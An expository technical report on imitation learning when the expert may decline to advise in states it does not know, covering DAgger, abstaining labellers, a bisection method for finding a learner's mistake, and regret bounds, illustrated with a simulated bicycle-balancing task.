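# Imitation learning when the expert may decline to advise in unfamiliar states

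## Imitation learning and the expert who may decline

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires a skill by copying an expert. The expert may be a person or a computer program that does the task well but runs too slowly for everyday use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say the learner aims to approximate the expert's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, from data the expert supplies. They prefer "expert" to "teacher" because "teacher" suggests knowledge distillation, a different technique in which one neural network reproduces the confidence another assigns to each possible answer.

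A learner that copies imperfectly will eventually reach a situation the expert would never have got into. The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do there, which assumes the expert can answer. Some experts cannot, or have no view. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Active Imitation Learning* that the expert be allowed to decline such questions, but they left open how a learner should use a refusal.

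### A bicycle as the running example

One test problem in that paper is a simulated bicycle that moves at constant speed. The rider has to keep it upright for 1,000 time steps, and if the bicycle falls, it stays fallen until the end.

A **state** is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the bicycle it consists of nine numbers: the lean of the frame, the angle of the handlebar, how fast each of these is changing, the angle to a goal, and the coordinates of the two tyres. An **action** is what the rider does at one step. The five actions are turning the handlebar either way, shifting the body either way, and doing nothing. The simulation then produces the next state, possibly with some randomness, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

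A **policy** π assigns an action to every state, and π* denotes the expert's policy. Judah and colleagues' bicycle expert was a hand-written controller that can keep the bicycle upright for up to 26,000 steps. The **horizon** T is the number of steps in an episode, here 1,000.

To compare the learner with the expert one needs a score. Let each step with the bicycle upright earn a reward of 1 and each step on the ground earn 0. The value V(π) of a policy is the total reward it collects on average over an episode, and the learner's **regret** is V(π*) − V(π). If the expert always finishes the ride and the learner always falls after 300 steps, the regret is 1,000 − 300 = 700. (The experiments in the 2014 paper scored a fallen step at −1, which simply doubles the figure.)

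The learner never receives this reward. It cannot learn by trial and error that falling is bad, because nothing in the simulation marks a fall as a failure. Everything it learns about good riding comes from the expert.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to use an expert is to record some rides and pair each state with the action the expert took in it. **Behaviour cloning** fits a policy to those pairs by supervised learning. With a small set of actions, like the bicycle's five, the usual penalty for one pair is −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner's policy gives to the expert's action. Training minimises the average penalty over all the pairs.

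Supervised learning normally assumes that the situations met in use resemble the ones in the training data. This assumption fails on a bicycle because the rider's own actions determine which situations come next. Suppose the learner steers slightly wrong at step 200, and the bicycle leans further than it ever did in the expert's recordings. The learner has to guess how to respond, does worse than before, and ends up in a state even less like the training data. This build-up of mistakes is called **compounding error**.

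*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists several causes of a policy's first mistake, including a model too small to reproduce the expert exactly, too few recordings, randomness in the environment and noisy sensors. Even a policy that picks the wrong action in only one of every thousand states along the expert's route has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a 1,000-step ride, if the errors are independent. On a bicycle, a single mistake may be serious. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon, a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) took as their starting point in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

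A low error on the recordings is therefore weak evidence of a good ride. Similarly, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical AI* that a robot's success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets when it acts on its own.

The literature on this problem divides states into **on-path states**, which the expert's own riding reaches, and **off-path states**, which it does not. Recordings contain only on-path states, and usually only some of those. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that, in at least one of the environments it constructs, a learner starting from certain points has a probability of at least one half of entering a state absent from the recordings. Whatever the learner does there is suboptimal under one of two reward functions, and its data do not show which one applies.

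### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

**Interactive imitation learning** fills the gap by consulting the expert about states that the learner itself reaches. Gao and colleagues separate three arrangements: the algorithm asks the expert for labels, the robot requests help when it judges that it needs some, or a human watches and takes over. The standard algorithm of the first type is **DAgger**, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It starts from a policy cloned from the expert's own rides and then repeats four steps:

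1. Run the learner's current policy for one or more episodes and record every state it visits.
2. Have the expert name the action π*(s) for each of those states.
3. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the data collected so far.
4. Retrain the policy on the enlarged data set.

In the basic version, the learner stays in control during step 1. If it leans too far, it keeps leaning, and the expert's answer is used only as a label for later training. After a few rounds, the data include the wobbles this learner tends to produce and how the expert would recover from them. Ross and colleagues also allow a variant in which the expert takes some of the steps during data collection, with a probability that shrinks each round. They found that the basic version, with no expert control after the first round, often worked best.

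DAgger remains a standard remedy for compounding error in robotics (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026). Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) isolated the contribution of off-path labels in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, in which they trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. With 26,373 labels each, a learner trained only on states from the expert's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, while one whose labels also covered states that the learner had reached succeeded in 87.8%. Since the number of labels was equal, the difference must come from which states were labelled.

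The expert in that experiment was a neural network with access to the exact position of every object in the simulator. It could produce an answer for any arrangement of the objects, and it did so for every state the learner visited. DAgger depends on this because step 2 has no provision for a state where the expert gives no answer. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* accordingly defines the expert as an oracle that one can query for the correct action in a given state.

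### Why an expert may have nothing to say

If we run DAgger on the bicycle and an early policy falls at step 50, the bicycle stays down until the episode ends. The expert then has to label 1,000 states, about 950 of which show a bicycle lying on the ground. The last few states before the fall are little better, because beyond a certain lean and speed of falling, no steering or shift of weight will prevent the crash.

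A hand-written controller still returns an action for these states because it is a formula that can be computed for any nine numbers. A human expert would reasonably ask what the point of choosing an action was. Judah and colleagues treat queries about such states as wasted effort for the expert and, in large numbers, as a serious obstacle to using the method with people.

They give two reasons an expert might decline to advise, and the bicycle example shows that one can apply without the other. The first is that no action matters. Once the fall is unavoidable, all five actions end in the same crash, so preferring one would be arbitrary. The second is that the expert never faces the choice. For example, a quick turn of the handlebar might still correct a lean that a good rider never gets into. The action matters a great deal there, but the rider has nothing to report because they have never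 had to make that choice.

The expert may also decline because they do not know the right action. People ride, drive and steer by feel, correcting each movement according to how the machine responds. Under DAgger the expert loses that response, because the learner is in control and the expert's chosen action is never carried out. *HG-DAgger* (2018) notes that human experts then get no feedback on their choices, which can make their labels worse. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) summarises work from 2017 in which Laskey and colleagues showed that asking people to label states a robot had reached could produce wrong labels and a poor policy. Plain demonstrations by the human could do better.

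The problem in those studies was bad answers, and neither result shows what would have happened if people could have declined. The results do show that people can answer every question without knowing every answer. An expert who must advise on an unfamiliar state may be guessing, and the learner will store the guess along with the sound advice.

### Three sources of advice

The learner's position depends on what it can get from the expert, and there are three cases to compare.

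With **recorded trajectories only**, the learner receives a fixed set of the expert's rides and cannot ask the expert anything. This is the behaviour cloning setting, which Judah and colleagues call passive imitation learning.

An **always-answering expert** returns π*(s) for every state s that the learner asks about, even one in which a bicycle is lying on its side. DAgger and the main analysis in the 2014 paper both assume such an expert.

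An **abstaining expert** answers some questions and declines others. Judah and colleagues described the idea in words but did not give a formal model. A simple model uses a set of states K, the **familiar region**. When asked about a state s, the expert returns π*(s) if s is in K, and otherwise returns a **refusal**, an explicit reply that there is no advice for that state.

| Source of advice | On-path state | Off-path state inside K | State outside K |
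|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories only | The expert's action, if a recording contains the state | Nothing | Nothing |
| Always-answering expert | π*(s) | π*(s) | π*(s) |
| Abstaining expert | π*(s) | π*(s) | Refusal |

The model is heavily idealised. It draws a sharp border around K, whereas a real rider would hesitate near the edge and sometimes guess. Inside K, the expert always answers with the action they would really take. Outside K, the expert refuses without explanation, so the learner gets the same reply to a hopeless fall as to an unfamiliar but recoverable wobble. The learner does not know K in advance and can find its border only by asking. Judah and colleagues also consider only helpful experts, who never refuse as a tactic.

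In this setting the expert may decline to advise, whereas a separate line of work lets the learner abstain. In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, a policy trained on demonstrations can halt partway through an episode when the environment no longer behaves as it did in training. The two can occur together, and a learner might well stop because its expert has declined to advise.

How much an abstaining expert can offer depends on the size of K. At its smallest, K contains only the on-path states. The expert can then advise only on situations that arise in its own riding, and the middle column of the table is empty. K may also include states near the path. For example, a cycling instructor who has caught many wobbling pupils can say what to do at leans that never occur in the instructor's own riding. Such an expert starts refusing further from the path, so a learner that has made a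 small mistake can still get help.

**K is closed under the expert** if acting as the expert does from any state in K never leads out of K. In symbols, if s is in K and P(s, π*(s), s′) > 0, then s′ is in K. This property matters in much of what follows. The bare path has it by construction, because any state that the expert's riding can lead to is itself on the path. A wider band may lack it. For example, the instructor may know the best response to a steep lean and also know that it fails one time in five, leaving the bicycle in a fall for which the instructor has no advice.

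When K is closed and the episode begins inside it, a learner that asked at every step and always obeyed would never leave K, and the expert would never decline to advise it about its current state. The learner can leave K only by acting on its own judgement and getting it wrong. But imitation is meant to produce a learner that can act without asking, so it eventually has to take that risk.

### The question as posed in 2014

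Judah and colleagues considered refusals because they wanted to save the expert's time. In what they call active imitation learning, the learner has unlimited use of a simulator of the task. It picks out individual states and asks the expert for the action in each. The aim is to find a policy with small regret while asking as few questions as possible, and **label complexity** is the number of expert answers needed to reach a given regret. In a bicycle-balancing task, for example, a learner that chooses its questions carelessly will ask many of them about states in which a fall can no longer be prevented.

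Most of the paper is about how to choose good questions for an expert who answers all of them. The proposal about refusals comes at the end, among the directions for future work, where the four authors write that it would be natural to let the expert declare a query "bad" and refuse to provide an action. Three of them had taken a first step in a 2011 workshop paper, where such replies influenced which states the learner asked about next but did not change the policy itself. The 2014 paper calls for a way to change the policy in response to a refusal, and suggests that a refusal marks a state to be avoided.

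## What a refusal tells the learner

Avoiding refused states, as Judah and colleagues suggested, is right for some refusals and wrong for others, because experts fall silent for different reasons.

| What the expert means | Example on the bicycle | What the learner should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | A steep lean that a quick turn might correct, but which this rider has never experienced | A right action may exist, but someone or something else has to supply it |
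| "No action matters" | A fall that nothing can now prevent | Any action will do |
| "You should not be here" | A violent wobble that only bad steering produces | An earlier action was wrong |
| "Carry on, this is fine" | An instructor runs alongside and keeps quiet while the pupil rides well | The pupil's own action was right |

Several of these can hold at once. For example, when a fall is unavoidable, no action matters, and usually the learner should never have reached that state.

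If the expert stays silent because the learner should not be in that state, but the learner takes the silence as approval, it stores its own action during the wobble as an approved one and trains on it. On the next ride it steers into the same wobble more confidently. It is just as bad for the learner to treat silence as a warning when the instructor speaks only if something goes wrong. The learner will then avoid riding upright and drift towards the wobbles, where it gets plenty of advice.

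A learner that takes "I do not know" to mean "no action matters" gives up too early. On a bicycle that is leaning steeply, for example, it acts arbitrarily and falls, although a quick turn would have kept it upright. The choice of action can also make no difference in a good state. On a steady bicycle, doing nothing and shifting the body slightly may work equally well, and an expert might decline to choose between them. If the learner marks that state as one to avoid, it learns not to ride steadily.

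People differ in what they mean by silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report that some human trainers who rewarded or corrected a learner's behaviour used a lack of feedback to mean "correct", while others used it to mean "incorrect". The researchers found that algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account can learn significantly faster by interpreting silence accurately. These trainers were commenting on behaviour they watched, however, and had not been asked to name an action.

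An explicit refusal is less ambiguous than silence. If the learner asks what to do in a state and the expert has a view, the expert will name the action, even if the learner was already about to take it. The learner therefore has to consider "carry on" as a possible meaning mainly when the expert watches and speaks up only when they see fit. Such an expert may also keep quiet because they were distracted or noticed too late. An unexplained refusal could still have any of the other three meanings.

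### Classification when the labeller may not know

Most of the theory about experts who decline comes from classification, where the learner sorts items into categories and can ask a labeller about individual items. The results depend heavily on which items the labeller declines to label.

In the mildest case, the teacher refuses at random. Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, modelled this with an incomplete membership oracle. For each possible item, a single biased coin toss decides whether the teacher will answer. With probability p, the teacher replies "I don't know" however often the learner asks, and otherwise it always answers correctly. The learner may also make an equivalence query, in which it proposes a complete rule and the teacher either confirms it or supplies an item that the rule gets wrong. The teacher always answers equivalence queries.

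The rules in their paper are monotone DNF formulas. An item has n yes-or-no features, and the rule accepts it if it has all the features on at least one of m lists. For example, "accept if features 1 and 4 are present, or if feature 3 is present" has two lists. To find a list, the learner takes an accepted item and removes features one at a time, asking after each removal whether the teacher still accepts the item. When no further removal gets a "yes", the remaining features should be one of the lists.

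An "I don't know" interrupts this process because the learner cannot tell whether the removed feature was needed. In Angluin and Slonim's algorithm, if single removals produce no "yes", the learner tries removing several features at once, up to a limit that depends on p. It also adds every unanswered item to its proposed rule as a guess, and later equivalence queries expose the wrong guesses. When the teacher leaves half of the items unanswered, removing one feature at a time is enough, and the expected number of queries is of order mn².

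The learner gets no information about the rule from the refusals, because the coin flip doesn't depend on it. The learner succeeds because enough of the other questions are answered. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer*, showed that few answers are enough. The conference version of their paper gives an expected number of queries of order (mn / (1 − p))², in the notation used here. If the teacher answers only one question in a hundred, this bound is 10,000 times larger than if the teacher always answers, but it is still polynomial.

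Refusals that cluster can do far more damage than random refusals on half of the items. Angluin and Slonim give an example in which an adversary silences the teacher on only the quarter of items that have both of the first two features. If every list in the rule contains those two features, the teacher is silent on every item that the rule accepts. The teacher can then reply only "no" or "I don't know", so the learner has to rely on equivalence queries alone, which takes exponential time for this class of rules.

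An abstaining expert's refusals are clustered too, because they cover everything outside the familiar region K. How much they harm the learner depends on whether it needs to know what to do there. In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) considered a case in which it does not. In their model, the teacher may answer incorrectly near the boundary between the categories, but typical examples do not come from that region. They showed that a learner can still learn, among other things, the intersection of two half-spaces, which is the set of points on the correct side of both flat boundaries.

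In this setting, a refusal is no more harmful than a wrong answer, because the learner can always substitute an arbitrary answer for it. Their result should therefore carry over to a teacher who declines near the boundary. The expert's bicycle rides never leave K, just as typical examples never come from the boundary region, but the result would not carry over directly to the bicycle because the learner's own mistakes can take it outside K.

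### When abstention is itself informative

A refusal can help the learner if the labeller is more likely to refuse some items than others and the pattern is related to what the learner wants to find. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest version of their problem, items are points on a line from 0 to 1, and an unknown threshold separates the two categories. The labeller may decline or give the wrong category, and the learner wants to locate the threshold to within ε.

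They use three conditions. Let x be the distance from a point to the threshold.

1. The labeller's rate of abstention never falls as x gets smaller, and the answers are wrong at most half the time.
2. The abstention rate is at most 1 − f(x), where f is a function that never falls as x grows, and the error rate among answers is at most ½(1 − Cx^β). Here C and β are constants, and a larger β means that the answers stay close to random further from the threshold.
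3. The abstention rate is exactly 1 − f(x), and f shrinks by at least some fixed fraction whenever x shrinks by a third or more.

The third condition rules out a flat abstention rate near the threshold. Yan and colleagues give the example of a labeller who abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If the threshold is at 0.3, those refusals do not help the learner locate it. If the rate is instead 1 − √x, where x is the distance from the threshold, it rises steeply near the threshold, and the learner can tell from more frequent refusals that it is getting close.

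The algorithm repeatedly queries the points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along the current interval. If the labeller abstains significantly more often at the middle than at the left-hand point, the threshold must be closer to the middle, and the learner can discard the leftmost quarter of the interval. The algorithm also compares the categories the labeller gives, and acts on whichever evidence becomes significant first. It does not need f, C or β as inputs.

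| Conditions that hold | Guarantee for locating the threshold to within ε |
|---|---|
| 1 only | Correct with high probability if the algorithm stops, but no bound on queries |
| 1 and 2 | About ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) queries |
| 1 and 3 | About 1 / f(ε/2) queries |

The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If f(x) = √x, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, they give roughly 10 queries under conditions 1 and 3 and 100,000 under conditions 1 and 2. The difference comes entirely from the refusals, because under conditions 1 and 3 the learner could ignore the labeller's answers and count only the abstentions. Yan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, although for the faster rate they prove this only when f is a power of x with an exponent of at most 2.

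They extend the method to items with d measurements, where the boundary is a surface instead of a point. This multiplies the number of queries by about ε^(−(d−1)/γ), where γ measures how smooth the surface is. The bicycle's state has nine numbers, so with γ = 2 and ε = 0.1 it would already need about 10,000 times as many queries.

Later work weakens the assumption that abstention follows a particular pattern. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) provides two methods of choosing questions when the labeller abstains at an unknown rate. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, separate the information from a query into two parts. If the labeller answers a given item with probability r, the total is

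r · J + r(1 − r) · qqᵀ.

J is the information in the label, which the learner receives only if the labeller answers. The second term is the information in whether the labeller answers, and the vector q measures how strongly the odds of an answer depend on the model's unknown quantities. Some of these quantities determine the correct categories, and others describe only the labeller's habits.

Abstention adds no information about the correct categories if the chance of an answer is unrelated to them, or if the learner cannot distinguish that relationship from the labeller's habits. In both cases, the second term of the formula is information about the labeller alone. If the labeller is almost certain to answer or to decline, r(1 − r) is close to zero, so the learner gains very little from seeing the expected outcome.

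Real people do seem to abstain more often on harder cases. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan used records of ten people sorting 2,999 consumer complaints by product. They answered about 97% of the time for the easiest tenth of complaints, according to a statistical model, and 83% for the hardest tenth. However, using this pattern helped only slightly. After 600 queries beyond a shared starting sample, a learner that used the information in abstentions had an error rate of 23.1%, against 23.2% for one that only allowed for the chance of getting no label. The difference was statistically significant overall, but for only one of the ten people individually.

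That experiment compared two complete methods. In simulations that isolated the value placed on abstentions, including this value reduced excess error by about 23% in one of six settings where abstention was informative. The results in the other five were inconclusive. Abstentions seem to add little when the learner also gets plenty of correct labels.

These results are also hard to apply to the bicycle for another reason. Yan and colleagues' learner benefits because the labeller hesitates where the correct category changes, but on the bicycle the border of K may be far from the lean at which the expert switches from steering left to steering right. The learner can use a refusal to locate the limit of the expert's familiarity, but it needs some other argument to get from there to an action.

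### What changes when the learner acts

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an imitation learner's mistakes affect which states it encounters later. Judah and colleagues point out that this undermines ordinary methods of choosing questions, which assume that the learner has a large sample of the relevant items. Here the relevant states are those the expert would visit, and to generate a sequence of them the learner would have to ask the expert for an action at every step.

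In the simple model, K, the set of states where the expert advises, contains every on-path state, so a refusal means the state must be off-path. An answer is less conclusive because K may also include off-path states.

The learner can also avoid entering a refused state, whereas a classifier that sorts complaints has to put each one somewhere, even if the labeller had no idea where it belonged. But to avoid the state, the learner has to know which of its earlier actions led to it, and a refusal at step 900 does not identify that action.

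### Finding a mistake by bisection

The following derivation is original to this report. It shows how a learner can get a correction by combining refusals with a few answers and a recording of its ride.

Let the ride pass through the states s₁, s₂, …, s_T, and suppose that s₁ is in K and s_T is outside it, as happens when the bicycle falls and stays down. The expert always gives the same reply to the same state. The learner proceeds as follows:

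1. Ask about the first and last states. The expert answers for s₁ and refuses for s_T, so set a = 1 and b = T.
2. Ask about the state halfway between a and b, rounding down.
3. If the expert answers, move a to that step. If the expert refuses, move b to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b = a + 1.

At every stage of the search, the expert has answered at step a and refused at step b. The search therefore ends at two consecutive states, s_a, where the expert answered, and s_(a+1), where it refused. This finds one of the learner's exits from K, even if the learner left and returned several times during the ride.

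Now suppose that K is closed under the expert, so that the expert's action in a familiar state can lead only to another familiar state. Because s_(a+1) lies outside K, P(s_a, π\*(s_a), s_(a+1)) = 0. The learner's action led from s_a to s_(a+1), so it had a positive probability of doing so and must differ from π\*(s_a). The learner therefore made a mistake at step a, in the sense that it departed from the expert's policy. It already has the correction because the expert named π\*(s_a) during the search.

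With T = 1,000, the initial gap between a and b is 999 steps. Each query at least halves the gap, give or take rounding, so ten queries are always enough to reduce it to one. With the two queries at the start, the maximum is 12. In general the maximum is 2 + ⌈log₂(T − 1)⌉, so a ride of 10,000 steps needs at most 16 queries.

For example, say the bicycle leaves K between steps 312 and 313 and never returns. After the learner checks both ends, it asks about step 500, and the expert refuses. The expert then answers at step 250, refuses at 375 and answers at 312. It refuses at 343, 327, 319, 315 and 313, and the search stops after 11 queries. The expert gave an action for only three of them, and the one for step 312 is the correction.

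DAgger would have queried the expert on all 1,000 states and received 312 labels instead of three, including corrections for any other mistakes before the exit. The bisection needs few queries to find one mistake, but it does not provide all the information in the full set of labels.

A similar search in automata learning shows why the meaning of a refusal matters. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of letters and accepts or rejects it. When a learner's proposed automaton gets a string wrong, Rivest and Schapire's method replaces a beginning of the string with the learner's own substitute and asks the teacher whether the result should be accepted. The teacher's verdict when none of the string is replaced differs from the verdict when all of it is, so the method can use bisection to find a point where the verdict changes. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of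 the string's length.

Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, studied a teacher who may reply "don't know" because several different automata would be acceptable and they disagree about the string. This is close to a refusal that means "no action matters". In one of their examples, the verdicts at seven successive points are 0, blank, blank, 1, blank, 1 and 1, where a blank is a "don't know". A blank at the midpoint does not show which half to search, so the guaranteed limit on queries becomes proportional to the string's length instead of logarithmic in it. The bicycle search avoids this because it looks for the point where answers change to refusals, and a refusal always means that this point is in the earlier half. It would lose that advantage if the expert also declined whenever two actions were equally good.

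### Where the bisection falls short

Closure guarantees that the search will find a disagreement. Without it, the learner may have acted exactly as the expert would have and been unlucky, like the pupil who copies the instructor's best response to a steep lean and falls anyway. To check this, the learner only has to compare its action at step a with the expert's. If they differ, the correction is valid whether or not K is closed. If they agree, the learner has found no mistake and has to look elsewhere.

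The search misses mistakes that stay inside K, because a learner that wobbles for the whole ride without going beyond the expert's experience never gets a refusal. It also misses an exit if the learner is back in K by the last step, because the expert does not refuse at the end of the ride. Even when the search succeeds, it may find a late mistake. If poor steering at step 200 gradually led to the exit at step 312, the correction may be a difficult rescue at the edge of K, whereas a small adjustment at step 200 would have been easier to learn. A narrow K reduces this problem. If K is only the expert's path, and the learner never returns after leaving it, the search finds the learner's first departure from the path.

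Departing from the expert's policy also does not always reduce reward. The learner might have found a good way of riding that the expert has never tried. The bisection would still mark this as a mistake, because a refusal shows only that the expert has no advice for the state that followed.

The learner must also be able to ask about earlier states. This is easy if a simulator stores the nine numbers for every step and the expert can judge a state from them. It is harder if the expert is a person who rides by feel, and impossible if the only available expert is watching the ride live and cannot go back.

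Finally, the refusals have to be consistent. If the expert also declines a random tenth of familiar states, as in Angluin and Slonim's model, any one of those refusals can send the search into the wrong half. The search in the example above queried three familiar states, at steps 1, 250 and 312, so it would have gone wrong with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

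## What an expert that always answers provides

How much a refusal harms the learner depends on how useful the answer would have been. Theorists have studied the usefulness of answers by comparing a learner that has only recordings of the expert with one that can ask an always-answering expert about any state it reaches. From 2010 onwards, the results seemed clearly to favour asking. A 2024 paper showed that much of the advantage came from how the earlier proofs counted errors, and researchers have since been working out on which problems asking still has an advantage.

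### One mistake on the expert's path

Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's path, meaning the probability that it disagrees with the expert in a state picked at random from the expert's rides. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic growth mentioned earlier. In terms of regret, the bound is

regret ≤ T²ε.

The bound follows from comparing the expert and the learner on identical bicycles that meet identical random disturbances. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, the two bicycles stay in the same state. The chance that they first diverge at step t is at most the learner's error rate at step t of the expert's ride. After that, the learner can lose at most one point per remaining step, so at most T in total. The error rates of the T steps add up to Tε, and multiplying by T gives the bound.

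With T = 1,000 and one error in 100,000 states, the learner loses at most 10 points. With one error in 1,000 states, the bound is 1,000 points, which is the most the learner could lose over the whole ride, so it guarantees nothing. Ross and colleagues point to tasks where the regret does grow this way, so a better proof can't help if we know only the learner's error rate on the expert's path.

### Labels for the learner's own states

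A different proof gives a better bound when the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let W_t be the average total reward if the learner rides the first t steps and the expert then takes over until the end. W_0 is the expert's value V(π\*), W_T is the learner's value V(π), and the regret is the sum of the differences in between:

V(π\*) − V(π) = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_(T−1) − W_T).

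Take one of these differences, W_(t−1) − W_t. In both rides the learner is in control for the first t − 1 steps, so both arrive at step t in the same kinds of state. At step t the expert acts in one ride and the learner in the other, and the expert finishes both. Write Q_t(s, a) for the total reward from step t onwards if the rider takes action a in state s and then rides as the expert would. The difference is the average of

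Q_t(s, π\*(s)) − Q_t(s, π(s))

over the states s that the learner reaches at step t. It is zero wherever the two agree. Where they disagree it is at most u, the **recoverability constant**, which is the most total reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. If ε′ is the learner's average rate of disagreement in the states it reaches itself, then

regret ≤ uTε′.

Off-path labels enter through the term π\*(s). The state s comes from the learner's riding, so it may be one the expert would never enter, but measuring or reducing ε′ requires knowing what the expert would do there. DAgger collects these labels, and an abstaining expert doesn't provide them for states outside K. The constant u also depends on the expert's off-path behaviour, because it describes how well the expert would ride on after the mistake, but the learner never has to observe that behaviour.

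How much this helps depends on u. On a bicycle with stabilisers, a bad turn might cost at most five points before an expert has it level again, so u is 5. With T = 1,000 and one error in 10,000 states, T²ε is 100 points and uTε′ is half a point. Using the same error rate for both somewhat favours the second bound, since ε and ε′ refer to different states and the learner may well make more errors in the awkward positions it gets itself into.

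On the ordinary bicycle, by contrast, one wrong action at a steep lean can turn a recoverable wobble into a fall that ends the ride. If the learner reaches such a lean early on, u is close to 1,000 and the two bounds are about the same. Ross and colleagues accept that u can be of order T in the worst case, but they expect it to stay small in tasks where the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake.

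DAgger's guarantee combines this bound with a result from online learning, the study of learners that must choose repeatedly while the data keep changing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, DAgger needs on the order of uT rounds to produce at least one policy with regret of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states visited across all N rounds. This assumes unlimited rides in each round. With only a few rides per round, the number of rounds rises to the order of u²T².

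### How many rides the learner needs

Neither bound gives the error rate after a given amount of training. Without recoverability, querying the expert may not help much. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that regret of order |S|T²/N is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert in every state it visits. Here |S| is the number of states and N is the number of episodes.

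A year later, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, added the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. They built an interactive learner that disagrees with the expert in at most about |S|/N of the states it reaches. Putting this into the uTε′ bound gives regret of order u|S|T/N. They proved that no interactive learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Learners with only recordings still face regret of order |S|T²/N. The proof uses a task with a bad state that the expert never visits and that has only one action leading out.

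Suppose there are 500 states, T is 1,000, u is 5 and we will accept a regret of 10. Leaving out constants, the learner needs either 50 million recorded rides or 250,000 of its own rides with an expert available to label them. The ratio between these two numbers is always T/u, which is 200 here. However, the lower bound for recordings holds only if there are at least as many actions as steps, which leaves the learner little chance of guessing the way out of the bad state, so the bound does not cover a bicycle with five actions.

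### Counting whole rides

These results made a strong case for an expert that always answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that case by treating an entire ride as one example. On each ride, the learner either matches the expert throughout or departs from it somewhere.

The idea is easiest to follow when no policy involves chance. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies and the expert's policy is one of them. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction p of the expert's rides. The probability that n recorded rides all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If the learner throws out every candidate that contradicts a recording, then with probability at least 1 − δ all the survivors have

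p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

A survivor rides exactly as the expert does except in that fraction of rides. In each of those it can lose at most R, the largest total reward available in an episode. Therefore

regret ≤ R · ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded rides and δ = 0.01, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.84% of rides and its regret is at most 18.4 points. The argument does not refer to off-path states. The learner has not learned how to recover from a wobble, but it seldom needs to, so the result would be the same if the expert declined to advise on wobbles.

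Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form for ordinary behaviour cloning. The penalties −ln π(a | s) for the steps of a ride add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would choose the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising their sum is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation for complete rides, and standard statistical results limit how far the learner's distribution of rides can be from the expert's. If the expert acts partly at random, the general guarantee is weaker, with regret shrinking in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no learner can succeed with substantially fewer episodes, even if it can query the expert at any step of its own rides.

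The T²ε bound remains correct, but it takes ε as given, and ε may be much smaller than people had assumed. When the same policy applies at every step, one ride provides 1,000 examples for learning it, so the error rate per state can fall by a factor of about T, which cancels one of the two factors of T in the bound. Rajaraman and colleagues had already noticed this in the special case where the expert follows a single linear rule throughout the episode. In that case, the regret of behaviour cloning grows in proportion to T.

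The same formula explains the quadratic dependence on T in their other results. If the expert may use a different rule at each step, then with A actions and |S| states there are A^(|S|T) possible policies, so ln|Π| is |S|T ln A. With R = T, the bound becomes |S|T² ln A / n. If the expert must use the same rule at every step, there are only A^|S| policies and the bound falls to |S|T ln A / n. The quadratic growth therefore applies to tasks where learning what to do at step 200 doesn't help at step 201, which is an unnatural assumption for a task like riding a bicycle.

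R can still depend on the horizon. The bicycle task gives one point per step, so R is 1,000, and a longer ride puts more reward at risk. In a task that gives one point for success at the end, R is 1 however long the episode lasts.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert exactly

The argument about whole rides requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. If the learner's network is too small, or the expert sees things that the learner doesn't, every candidate will act differently from the expert in some states, however many recordings the learner has.

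Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, separate this problem from compounding error. In their experiments with language models, learning from recorded examples was enough to match the expert when the learner could represent the expert's policy. They prove that when the learner cannot represent it, learning from recordings hits a limit even in one-step episodes, where errors cannot compound. They also identify conditions under which interactive learning still performs well.

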